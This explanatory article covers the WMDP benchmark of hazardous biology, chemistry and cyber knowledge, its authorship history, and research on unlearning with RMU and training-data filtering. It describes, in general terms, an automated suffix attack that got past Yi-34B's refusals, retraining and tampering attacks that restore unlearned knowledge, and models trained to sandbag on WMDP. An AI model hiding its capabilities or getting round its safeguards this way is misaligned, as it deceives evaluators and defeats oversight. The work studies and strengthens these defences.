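# Ruoyu "Fish" Wang and the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge

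## What WMDP is and what is known of Wang's part in it

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a public set of multiple-choice questions used to estimate how much a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) knows that would help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, released it with academic partners in March 2024. The revised version has 3,668 questions, of which more than half (1,987) are on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ruoyu "Fish" Wang of Arizona State University, who studies how to find flaws in software without seeing its source code, is one of the 57 authors listed on arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before formal publication.

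### Why the authors built it

In 2023 a White House executive order called for investigation into whether AI could help malicious actors develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons. Governments and the large AI companies were already designing tests for this. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) objected that developers kept these tests private, so outside researchers could not use them to try out remedies. They also objected that the tests were too narrow. One might check whether a model could build a biological weapon from start to finish, and another whether it could hack well enough to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company's computers. A model that fails a few such tests may still help an attacker in a way nobody thought to check.

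A public test that listed the most dangerous facts would serve as a manual, so the WMDP team wrote questions about knowledge close to the dangerous material: its precursors, neighbours and components. For example, research into making existing pathogens spread more easily is a precursor to designing new ones, and a model that does badly on questions about the first would probably do badly on questions about the second. The "proxy" in the name refers to this method, in which researchers measure one thing in place of another because they expect the two to vary together. The team also dropped questions that experts flagged as too sensitive. Two further experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive material, and outside lawyers helped the team assess the set against US export controls.

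The work cost more than $200,000, about $55 for each question in the revised set. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement, describes a consortium of over twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners, which the Center convened with Scale AI. Nathaniel Li of the Center and Alexander Pan of the University of California, Berkeley, were joint first authors. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, were the advisers.

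A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, used to compare models. Each WMDP question has four answer choices, labeled A to D. A program gives the model each question, takes the letter the model rates most probable, and counts how often that letter is right. Random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the benchmark came out, scored 82.2% on the biology questions, 64.7% on chemistry and 55.3% on cybersecurity. Zephyr-7B, a much smaller open model, scored 63.7%, 45.8% and 44.0%. All four models tested scored lowest on cybersecurity.

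Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to be of much help to an attacker. A model with a high score may still be harmless, they argue, because it may be unable to combine its knowledge into the right sequence of steps. They therefore suggest examining high-scoring models more closely, for instance by having biosecurity experts try to draw dangerous help out of them.

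The benchmark's other purpose is to test unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. AI companies mostly rely on training their models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get round the refusals. Companies can also filter dangerous text out of the training data, but an attacker who can train the model further can put it back. If unlearning works, a user who gets past the refusals still can't get the hazardous knowledge from the model. Earlier research on unlearning grew out of privacy law and dealt mostly with deleting particular records or facts, and researchers had no public way to measure the removal of a whole field of knowledge. With WMDP they can check that a model's score falls towards 25% while its score on MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge, stays the same. The WMDP paper also introduced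 an unlearning method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), which the revised version replaced with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU).

The WMDP paper expresses less confidence about unlearning in cybersecurity than in biology. Most knowledge of how to attack a computer also helps in defending one, so removing it makes a model less useful to defenders too. The paper proposes giving ordinary users the altered model and letting vetted people, such as security professionals, use the original.

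### Wang's field

Wang is an associate professor in Arizona State's School of Computing and Augmented Intelligence. The faculty page *Ruoyu Wang* (Ryan, 2020) lists his field as system security, with an emphasis on automated binary program analysis and reverse engineering. He received his first degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2013 and his doctorate from the University of California, Santa Barbara, according to Internet Society's *Fish Wang*. He is a co-director of a security laboratory at Arizona State, according to *Ruoyu Wang*, an entry in InfoconDB, a database of security conferences. Yan Shoshitaishvili, another of the laboratory's directors, is also an author of the WMDP paper.

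Binary analysis means working out what a compiled program does, and where it is vulnerable, without its source code. Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor runs. Compiling removes the programmer's comments and most of the names. Software companies usually ship only the binary.

A program might ask for a user's name and store it in 64 bytes of memory. In the binary, an analyst finds an instruction that sets aside 64 bytes and a loop that copies characters until it reaches a zero, but no variable labelled "name". Nothing in the loop stops it at 64 bytes, so a longer name will spill into the neighbouring memory, which often holds the address of the instruction that the program should run next. An attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully may be able to change that address and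 take control of the program.

Doing this by hand is slow, and much of Wang's work has gone into automating it. He is a co-founder and core developer of angr, an open-source platform for binary analysis. One of its techniques, symbolic execution, treats the program's input as an unknown, x, and tracks the conditions x must meet to reach each point in the program. If a risky instruction runs only when 3x + 7 equals 40, angr passes the equation to a solver, which returns x = 11, an input that reaches the instruction. SoS-VO's *Yan Shoshitaishvili*, a profile on a site for security researchers, credits angr with a part in hundreds of research papers and in the discovery of thousands of security bugs. InfoconDB's *Fish Wang* also lists Wang's interests as including automated exploit generation, in which software writes the attack after a flaw is found.

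Wang also belongs to Shellphish, a team that competes in "capture the flag" contests, in which hackers break into practice systems. Shellphish came third in the 2016 final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Machines had to find, exploit and repair flaws in unfamiliar binaries without human help. Shoshitaishvili led the team's entry. The Internet Society's biography gives the correct year for the final, but Arizona State University's *Fish Wang* misdates it to 2018. The university's news profile of Wang lists later work, including a project funded by the National Science Foundation to make malware easier for researchers to understand, and an AI-powered security system from Shellphish.

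### The author lists

Wang's name is on some versions of the WMDP paper and missing from others. Authors can replace a paper on arXiv as often as they like, and the server keeps every version under its own number. It also keeps a record for the paper, with an author list that the submitter types in separately, so that list can differ from the one printed on the paper.

| Author list | Date | Ruoyu Wang | Yan Shoshitaishvili |
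|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 5 March 2024 | absent | named |
| Versions 3 and 4 | late April 2024 | absent | named |
| Version 7 | May 2024 | named | named |
| Proceedings of ICML 2024 | July 2024 | absent | named |
| Version 8 | 26 November 2026 | absent | named |
| Record on arXiv | as of version 8 | named | named |

Wang's name thus entered the printed list after version 4 and no later than version 7, within a few weeks in the spring of 2024. One printed list without him has 56 names, which are all of the record's 57 except his.

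Scale AI's web page for the paper by Li and colleagues names Wang and is dated 5 March 2024, but someone must have updated it after the paper was revised. Its abstract describes 3,668 questions and RMU, while the first release had 4,157 questions and CUT. The page is therefore no evidence of who the authors were in March.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published the paper that July. The proceedings list 46 authors, leaving out Wang and ten others. The omission doesn't mean that the eleven did little, since one of them, Long Phan of the Center for AI Safety, is among five people the arXiv paper marks as third co-authors, a rank above most of the list. Conferences often restrict changes to the author list once a paper is under review, which might explain the shorter list, but nobody has publicly given a reason.

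Version 8, the newest, came out two and a half years after version 7 but prints the text of the first release. It has the old author list, which omits Wang, and describes a larger set of questions and an unlearning method that the authors had already replaced. The new material is in the policy references, which now include a White House order of January 2025 and the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The simplest guess is that whoever prepared the file started from an old one and so lost Wang's name along with the rest of the revision. The record for version 8 still names him.

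Three other authors share his surname: Alexandr Wang and Jean Wang of Scale AI, and Zifan Wang of the Center for AI Safety. His full name is also common enough that dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists him as *Ruoyu Wang 0001* to distinguish him from others with the same name.

Wang is credited as a co-author of the arXiv paper, but no known account by him, the university or the project describes what he did for it. The paper has no statement of who contributed what. It marks two first co-authors, three second, five third and two advisers. Wang is among the 45 without a mark and is 52nd in the author list, just before Shoshitaishvili. The project's website, in a copy that Longterm Wiki stored in March 2026, gives only "The WMDP Team" as its byline.

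The largest share of the cybersecurity questions concerns finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, partly by reading machine code. Few people know that subject better than Wang, but his expertise does not show that he worked on those questions. Shoshitaishvili knows the subject equally well and was on the author list from the start, so the project had such an expert whatever Wang's part was. Not everyone who helped became an author. The acknowledgments thank some two dozen people and firms for "assistance and feedback", including RET2 Systems, a company that specialises in finding and exploiting software flaws.

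## How the cybersecurity questions were built

The project's experts first wrote threat models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #32*. These described how an attack might go and where a language model's knowledge would help the attacker. Academics and technical consultants then worked out what an attacker would need to know at each step and wrote multiple-choice questions about it.

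### The stages of an attack

Li and colleagues divide a cyberattack into four stages: reconnaissance, weaponization and vulnerability discovery, exploitation, and post-exploitation. They draw on earlier descriptions of how hackers work by the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin and by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

During reconnaissance, attackers collect whatever information they can about the target. Much of it comes from open sources such as Google or Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The questions cover basic concepts and specific reconnaissance techniques.

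In weaponization and vulnerability discovery, attackers look for a flaw in the target's software and write an exploit, code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. The questions test whether a model can reason about programs, interpret raw data such as files and network traffic, and recognise what well-known security tools are for. A few involve writing a very simple exploit.

During exploitation, attackers launch the exploit to deliver a payload, which is code that does what they want, such as secretly letting them back in later or crashing the machine. The questions on this stage cover common frameworks such as Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits that professional security testers also use. During post-exploitation, attackers try to keep control of the machine without being noticed, often through a hidden connection to a server they run. Here the questions cover tools such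 as Cobalt Strike, which manages machines that an attacker or tester has broken into.

Li and colleagues put most of the questions in weaponization and vulnerability discovery because they consider this stage often the hardest part of an attack. Finding a flaw in a valuable target and writing a working exploit takes great skill and sometimes years. But only one person or team has to do it, because once somebody packages the exploit in a framework, people who could never have written it can run it. Li and colleagues also expected language models to be especially useful at this stage, since models that can use tools and take in long texts handle large amounts of messy data well.

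| Category | Stage | Questions | Share of WMDP-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | none | 271 | 13.6% |
| Reconnaissance | reconnaissance | 20 | 1.0% |
| Assembly review | weaponization and vulnerability discovery | 283 | 14.2% |
| Function review | weaponization and vulnerability discovery | 300 | 15.1% |
| Packet dissection | weaponization and vulnerability discovery | 298 | 15.0% |
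| Other weaponization | weaponization and vulnerability discovery | 361 | 18.2% |
| Exploitation | exploitation | 272 | 13.7% |
| Post-exploitation | post-exploitation | 182 | 9.2% |

Weaponization and vulnerability discovery accounts for 1,242 of the 1,987 questions, about 63%. Reconnaissance has only 20, too few to be a good measure of a model's knowledge of the subject, since each answer changes the score by five percentage points.

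Packet dissection means reading the raw bytes that computers send each other over a network. Function review presumably means reading one function, a self-contained piece of a program, in source code. Assembly is a readable form of the machine instructions in a binary.

A harmless invented question on assembly might show three instructions, `mov eax, 5`, `add eax, 3` and `shl eax, 1`, and ask what number eax holds at the end. Eax is a register, a small storage slot in the processor. The first instruction puts 5 in it and the second adds 3. The third shifts the bits one place to the left, which doubles the number, so the answer is 16. The options might be 8 (A), 9 (B), 13 (C) and 16 (D). Overlooking the doubling gives A, and doubling before adding gives C.

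### What the revision removed

The first release of WMDP-Cyber had 2,225 questions, 238 more than the revised version. Assembly review fell from 410 questions to 283 and function review from 380 to 300, which together account for 207 of the 238 questions cut. The other six categories lost 31 questions in total, about 2%. The same revision cut 247 biology questions and four chemistry questions.

In their paper, Li and colleagues don't explain the cut. Assembly review and function review are the categories closest to Wang's field of binary analysis, but the counts don't show who wrote those questions or who removed them.

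Scores on the two versions are not quite comparable. Zephyr-7B, the small open model, scored 42.9% on the first release and 44.0% on the revised one. Yi-34B, a larger open model from the Chinese company 01.AI, went from 45.8% to 49.7%. The scores may have risen because the removed questions were harder than the rest, or because some had faulty answers. But the two models' scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, also moved by a few tenths of a point although MMLU had not changed, so the team must have changed something in its testing procedure too. The published figures don't show how much of the rise came from that.

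### Keeping dangerous detail out

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. General knowledge, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware, is harmless, and they want a model to keep it. The most hazardous knowledge, such as how to attack a power grid, would directly serve a serious attack. WMDP's questions cover the middle level, which in cybersecurity includes vulnerability research and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions).

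The writers asked about precursors of the dangerous material and about closely related material. In chemistry, for example, synthesis includes both harmless and highly sensitive questions, so the writers chose ones that came close to being highly sensitive but were not.

Li and colleagues illustrate components with an example from cybersecurity. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger, and a means of infecting the target. A question can cover one of these parts without explaining how to put a working weapon together, and an attacker who doesn't understand one of them will struggle to build the whole. Many components also have legitimate uses, so the writers favoured those that are mainly offensive.

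That rule is hard to follow in assembly review and packet dissection. A defender reads a piece of malware's assembly and dissects the packets it sends to learn what it does, and an attacker might do the same with a target's software.

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. Experts flagged sensitive questions using their own judgement of the risks, without a common definition.

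Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so the cybersecurity questions didn't go through the extra check by two more experts. This seems reasonable for questions about well-known tools, because their public manuals explain far more than a multiple-choice question could. The case for skipping the check is weaker for questions about finding flaws, because fewer people have that skill. Li and colleagues report removing 122 sensitive questions from biology but give no figure for cybersecurity.

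The legal review dealt with two sets of US export rules. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military equipment and related technical information. The Export Administration Regulations cover commercial goods, software and technology, including many that also have military uses. Publishing a file on the internet makes it available abroad, so these rules can apply to a set of questions.

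### From answer to score

Each test prompt begins with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, followed by the question, its four options and the word "Answer:". The prompt includes no solved examples. Li and colleagues ran the open models through a public testing program, which makes it easier for others to repeat the test. They tested GPT-4 by hand with the same wording.

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next piece of text, but the scoring program compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. For the invented question about eax, suppose the model gives 16% to D, 12% to A, 8% to C and 4% to B. The remaining 60% goes to other text, such as the "I" that would begin "I can't help with that". The program takes D as the answer because it is the most probable of the four letters, and the model gets the point. If the model had given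 A 17%, the program would have taken A instead and given no credit.

A model can therefore score well on questions it would refuse to answer in conversation. That suits a test of knowledge, since an attacker may get past the refusals. But as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the score doesn't show whether the model would give users the information in a helpful form when they needed it.

A model that guesses at random will get about 497 of the 1,987 questions right, and its score will rarely fall outside 23% to 27%. Guessing also inflates the scores of better models. If a model reliably answers a share k of the questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, GPT-4's 2024 score of 55.3% corresponds to reliably answering about 40% of the questions. The formula is only a rough guide, because a model that can rule out one or two options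 will do better than chance.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

| Model | WMDP-Cyber score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0% | Li and colleagues, 2024 |
| Yi-34B | 49.7% | Li and colleagues, 2024 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0% | Li and colleagues, 2024 |
| GPT-4 | 55.3% | Li and colleagues, 2024 |
| Muse Spark | 89.8% | Meta, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.1% | Meta, 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | Meta, 2026 |
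| GPT-5.4 | 91.0% | Meta, 2026 |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | 91.1% | Meta, 2026 |

In 2024, GPT-4, the strongest model tested, scored 11 points higher in cybersecurity than Zephyr-7B, the weakest. The gap was larger in biology and chemistry, at 18 or 19 points.

The main results in the WMDP paper give only one cyber score per model, so they don't show which parts of an attack a model can answer questions about. A model could get every question outside the weaponization and vulnerability discovery category right, answer the 1,242 questions in that category at random, and score about 53%, close to GPT-4's result. Another model could get the same score by doing moderately well in every category. Telling the two apart would require a separate score for each category.

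The 2026 scores come from Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, published that June. Its two listed contacts, Nathaniel Li and Summer Yue, also co-wrote the WMDP paper. Muse Spark Contemplating is a version of the Muse Spark model in which several copies work on a problem and reason at length before answering.

All five models in the report scored within 1.3 points of one another on WMDP-Cyber, a difference of about 26 of its 1,987 questions. The margin of error on a score near 90% is also about 1.3 points either way, so the benchmark can hardly rank these models, though it separated those of 2024 quite clearly.

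Meta probably didn't score the answers exactly as Li and colleagues had. In its biology and chemistry tests, Meta left out questions that a model refused to answer and used another model to recover correct answers that were badly formatted. Li and colleagues compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, which requires neither step.

Some of the 36-point rise since GPT-4 may also come from letting models reason before they answer. GPT-4 had to choose a letter immediately. A reasoning model can work through the three instructions in the eax question one at a time, noting the register's value after each. That would help most with questions about code and least with questions about what a particular tool is for.

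Not all developers have relied on WMDP to test cybersecurity since Meta's report. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published in August 2026, lists WMDP among its biology and chemistry tests and has four other tests for cybersecurity, including CyberGym and CVE-Bench.

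## How RMU removes knowledge from a model

Li and colleagues developed RMU as a safeguard for when a model's refusals fail, because an attack can't extract knowledge the model lacks. In one test, they reworded a WMDP-Cyber question so that Yi-34B refused to answer it. They then ran an automated attack that searches for a string of odd text to add to the request, and the model answered after fewer than 50 steps.

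### The method step by step

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as input. RMU retrains a model so that hazardous text produces useless activations at one layer, while ordinary text produces the same activations as before.

The training uses a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, on which the model should stay unchanged. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for passages about cyberattacks. They kept those that another language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for technical detail about attacking. For biology, they used the research papers behind the WMDP questions. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues did not train on the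 questions themselves, because they wanted to remove a whole field of knowledge using a limited sample of it.

RMU starts by drawing a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and scaling it to length 1. The result, u, is a direction that stays fixed throughout training. Multiplying u by a chosen number c gives the target, c·u. RMU also keeps a frozen copy of the original model. Each round of training then computes two losses, which are numbers that training tries to make small:

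- The forget loss is the squared distance between the model's activations on hazardous text and c·u.
- The retain loss is the squared distance between the model's activations on ordinary text and the frozen copy's activations on the same text.

The total loss is `L = L_forget + α·L_retain`, where α sets how heavily changes on ordinary text are penalized. Li and colleagues compute the loss at a single layer and update weights only in that layer and the two before it, which saves enough memory to apply RMU to a model as large as Yi-34B. For Zephyr-7B they chose layer 7, so only layers 5 to 7 change.

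Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two for simplicity. If u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 6.5, the value for Zephyr-7B, the target is (3.9, 5.2). If a passage about writing exploits gives the activations (1, 0), its forget loss is (1 − 3.9)² + (0 − 5.2)² = 8.41 + 27.04 = 35.45.

Suppose the activations on a Wikipedia article have drifted 0.1 from the original model's. The squared distance is 0.01, which is multiplied by Zephyr's α of 1,200. The drift therefore adds 12 to the forget loss of 35.45, for a total of 47.45. The next update pushes the activations on the exploit passage from (1, 0) towards (3.9, 5.2) and those on the article back towards their original values. A drift of 0.2 would add 48, more than the forget loss, so training can reduce the total only through changes that barely affect the activations on ordinary text.

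If training succeeds, all hazardous passages end up at roughly the same point. Another exploit passage that began at (0, 2) would also finish near (3.9, 5.2), so the later layers would receive nearly the same input for both. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that if the activations equal c·u plus a little random noise, the model's scores for possible next words become partly random too. The model then has low confidence in any of those words and produces wrong answers or nonsense.

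Dang and colleagues also found that RMU works less well in the middle and later layers. Activations there can already be longer than c, in which case the forget loss does not converge. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, scales the target's length to the size of the activations and works at most layers.

### Why RMU replaced CUT

CUT, the method in the first release, had the more intuitive aim of pushing the model's activations on hazardous text towards ignorance during training. For a topic such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), it took the activations for a prompt calling the model a novice and subtracted those for a prompt calling it an expert. The result was intended to represent the direction of ignorance.

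Li and colleagues found that CUT worked because it made the activations much larger, not because of the "novice" direction. They replaced that direction with a random one, kept the length the same, and got the same performance from a simpler method, which they called RMU.

When Li and colleagues attacked the RMU version of Yi-34B, it produced stray letters and commas. A novice would still answer a hard question in sentences, so RMU probably doesn't turn an expert into a novice.

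### Results in 2024

| Model | Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | none | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 65% |
| Zephyr-7B | LLMU | 59.5% | 39.5% | 44.7% | 53% |
| Zephyr-7B | SCRUB | 43.8% | 39.3% | 51.2% | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B | SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 40.7% | 52% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 45% |
| Yi-34B | none | 75.3% | 49.7% | 72.6% | 84% |
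| Yi-34B | RMU | 30.7% | 29.0% | 70.6% | 46% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | none | 74.8% | 52.0% | 68.2% | 80% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | RMU | 34.0% | 30.8% | 67.1% | 58% |

RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP scores to near the 25% expected from guessing, and its MMLU score fell by one point. On WMDP-Cyber, the model's score fell from 44.0% to 28.2%. After a rough correction for guessing, these scores correspond to reliably knowing about 25% of the answers before RMU and about 4% after.

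The three older methods did much worse. LLMU trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to differ from the original's predictions on the forget set and match them on the retain set. SSD finds the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set and shrinks them. On Zephyr-7B, each method removed less hazardous knowledge than RMU and damaged general knowledge more. LLMU and SCRUB also ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation. Its score on a conversation test fell from 7.33 to 1.00 with LLMU and 1.43 with SCRUB, compared with 7.10 with RMU.

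The comparison is a little unfair to SCRUB and SSD, which other researchers designed for image classifiers. Li and colleagues adapted both to text. They note that SCRUB does poorly without most of the training data on the unwanted subject, and they didn't have that much of it.

The researchers did not remove chemistry knowledge because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. Zephyr-7B's chemistry score stayed at 45.8%.

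### The cost to defenders

After RMU, Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's computer security questions fell from 65% to 45%, and Yi-34B's fell from 84% to 46%, a loss that the average MMLU score doesn't show. These questions cover introductory material, which Li and colleagues wanted a model to keep. Zephyr-7B's score in college computer science only fell from 50% to 49%, so the damage was mostly confined to security. Similarly, in biology, virology scores fell to about the level of guessing, while college biology scores fell by five points.

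The choice of retain set is a likely cause. General encyclopedia articles do little to help a model separate introductory security from hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues collected a more specific retain set for cybersecurity, with text on subjects such as operating systems and databases. But RMU worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, because related text tended to restore the knowledge that RMU was meant to remove.

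For defenders, Li and colleagues propose structured access, which lets vetted users have the original model. OpenAI had already let outside testers use versions of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. A company that offers structured access has to check who its customers are and what they intend, much as banks do. This may work for a large security firm, but a student or the only administrator at a small company might find it hard to qualify. Structured access can't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because publishing the original would give it to attackers as well as defenders.

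### Whether the knowledge is gone

A model can score 25% because it has lost the knowledge or because it can no longer use it. To find out which, Li and colleagues trained probes, simple programs that try to read the right answer from a model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. The automated attack that had overcome Yi-34B's refusals also failed on the unlearned version, which still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. But they tried the attack on only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, which is too few to show much.

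The probes are weaker evidence of removal than they seem. They read activations, which RMU scrambles, so they would probably fail even if the knowledge remained in the weights, and RMU leaves most layers unchanged.

Li and colleagues then applied CUT to Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr-7B, and trained the unlearned model further on text from the cybersecurity forget set. Its WMDP-Cyber score recovered, and they concluded that RMU doesn't reduce the risk from open models. They consider such retraining outside their threat model, which concerns companies that keep their weights private. Even if such a company lets customers train its model, it can apply unlearning afterwards, just before deploying it.

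*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) sets a strict standard for removal. For example, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the model's weights should differ only by chance from those of a model that had learned and unlearned 1949 instead. In mathematical terms, the mutual information between the weights and the answer should be zero.

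To estimate how far methods fall short of this, Deeb and Roger gave unlearned models further training that could not itself have taught them the test answers, so any answers that came back must still have been in the weights. For RMU and the other methods they tried, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same training. Guessing accounts for part of that figure. If the original model scored 60% on four-choice questions, for example, guessing would score 25%, which is 42% of the original's score. But 88% of the original's score would be 53%, far above guessing, so most of the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed.

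However, it does matter whether a model is private or open. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods on a version of Meta's Llama 3. RMU cut its WMDP-Bio score from 70% to 26%. The best attack using only prompts raised the score to 34%, and the best attack that altered the model itself raised it to 57%. RMU held up better than every other method except TAR, which stayed at 36% but left the model barely able to write. A private model with RMU thus has some protection, though Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which hand-written prompts did get hazardous knowledge out of RMU models.

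Work from 2026 has mostly confirmed that the knowledge survives. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* tested RMU and several other well-known methods, and none prevented a model from relearning the WMDP-Bio material. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, current methods mainly obscure knowledge, which makes them about as fragile as the refusal training they were meant to improve on.

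A low WMDP score is poor evidence that knowledge has been removed. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), researchers lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Cyber score from 43.1% to 26.5% by redirecting activations while the model was running, and MMLU fell by less than a point. That score is lower than RMU's 28.2%, but all the knowledge was still in the model because its weights hadn't changed.

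Some newer methods last longer. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds protection against retraining to NPO, another unlearning method. After a relearning attack on Zephyr-7B, WMDP-Bio accuracy was 63% with NPO alone and 36% with the protection. This is a clear improvement, but the method's own developers reported it, and earlier defences have looked strong until other people attacked them.

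### Filtering the training data

Filtering hazardous text out of the training data leaves nothing to unlearn, but an attacker can still teach the model the hazardous knowledge through further training. Later experiments have measured how much training that takes.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their simplest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8 to 9% of the documents. A more selective version used a small classifier to review these documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. The filtered models resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what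 the safeguards added after training could withstand.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared RMU with filtering training data. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They filtered the data by either dropping whole documents or hiding only the medical words and phrases within them. They measured how much further training each model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. At their largest size, 1.8 billion weights, the model with hidden words needed 13 times as much further training as the RMU model, and the one with dropped documents needed 1.5 times as much. RMU's disadvantage grew with model size, so it may compare even worse on much larger models.

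The most durable results so far come from combining filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine as a stand-in. They filtered out medical documents, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they used some of those documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting them. The resulting model, which had about a billion weights, needed 20 times as much retraining to relearn the medical knowledge as a model with filtering alone. Adding RMU to a filtered model increased the retraining needed by only about half.

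Even so, about 2 million tokens of medical text, roughly a ten-thousandth of the model's original training data, were enough to restore its ability to predict medical papers. Glarou and Jaggi used this ability to measure recovery, and it may return sooner than the ability to answer medical questions. But the result suggests that undoing the suppression can take a determined attacker little effort even when it is "20 times harder".

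None of these three experiments filtered out cybersecurity, where harmful knowledge is probably harder to separate from useful knowledge. *ConceptGuard* (2026) notes that filtering out a concept with both good and bad uses removes the good ones too. Filtering would therefore leave defenders with much the same problem as RMU does.

A filtered model can also use hazardous information that it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models did well on biothreat questions. This is a weakness in a model that can search the web, though a person with the same search tool could often find the information anyway. The same ability could be useful to a company that controls access to its model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive material in a separate database that the model can consult only for trusted users.

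## Whether WMDP scores track real offensive capability

Li and colleagues take a low WMDP score as a sign that a model would be little help to an attacker, but a high score only as a reason to test the model further. They suggest flagging any model that scores above a threshold, but they don't say what it should be.

A low WMDP score does not always mean that a model lacks offensive capability. The unlearning method RMU can hide knowledge without removing it, and a model with web search can look up what it doesn't know. Models can also learn to underperform on purpose, and Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained some to do so on WMDP in *Exploration Hacking*.

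### The withheld questions

The WMDP paper's only direct evidence that the benchmark is a proxy for hazardous knowledge comes from biology. The team tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP-Bio and on the 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive, both before and after unlearning with RMU. Each time, the model did about equally well on the two sets.

The result suggests that RMU suppressed the most sensitive knowledge as well as the milder kind. This is reassuring because the team published only the milder questions, so RMU might have suppressed only the knowledge they cover.

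The test is weak evidence that WMDP is a good proxy in general. It used one small model, and with 122 questions the margin of error is 8 or 9 points either way. RMU also does broad damage, lowering even introductory virology scores to chance, so the two scores might have fallen together even if the sets measured rather different things. And since both sets were written through the same process, a trick that helps with one would probably help with the other.

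Li and colleagues nonetheless cite this test as showing that models with lower scores are "less capable for malicious use". That goes too far, because the test only compares answers to questions with answers to other questions. They ran no similar test in cybersecurity, although a direct check is easiest there because researchers can safely let a model attack a practice network but not build a pathogen.

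### What the questions measure

A model may answer a question correctly because it has memorised a sentence, without understanding the subject. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, especially in biology, where the writers took many questions from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. An attacker who only needs the fact may not care whether the model understands it. Understanding matters more for questions about assembly code, since a real target will run different code. The benchmark has also been public since March 2024, so newer models may have memorised its questions and answers in training, which would raise their scores without making them more useful to an attacker.

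Some questions can also be answered from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, and that three models shown only the options scored between 50% and 55%. All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 if they had guessed independently. The highest scorer, Llama 3.3, was reportedly trained on data ending in December 2023, before WMDP came out, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

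O'Brien and colleagues then compared three of their own models on the two groups of questions. Two of the models were trained on data with most of the text on biological threats removed.

| Training data | All questions | The 405 answerable from the options | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

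Leaving out the 405 questions lowers the unfiltered model's score by almost 10 points, so WMDP-Bio probably overstates what models know. But the 405 questions still have some value, because exploiting their answer options seems to take some biology. If superficial clues were enough, filtering out biology should have made little difference, but it lowered scores on these questions by 17 to 24 points, compared with about 9 on the rest.

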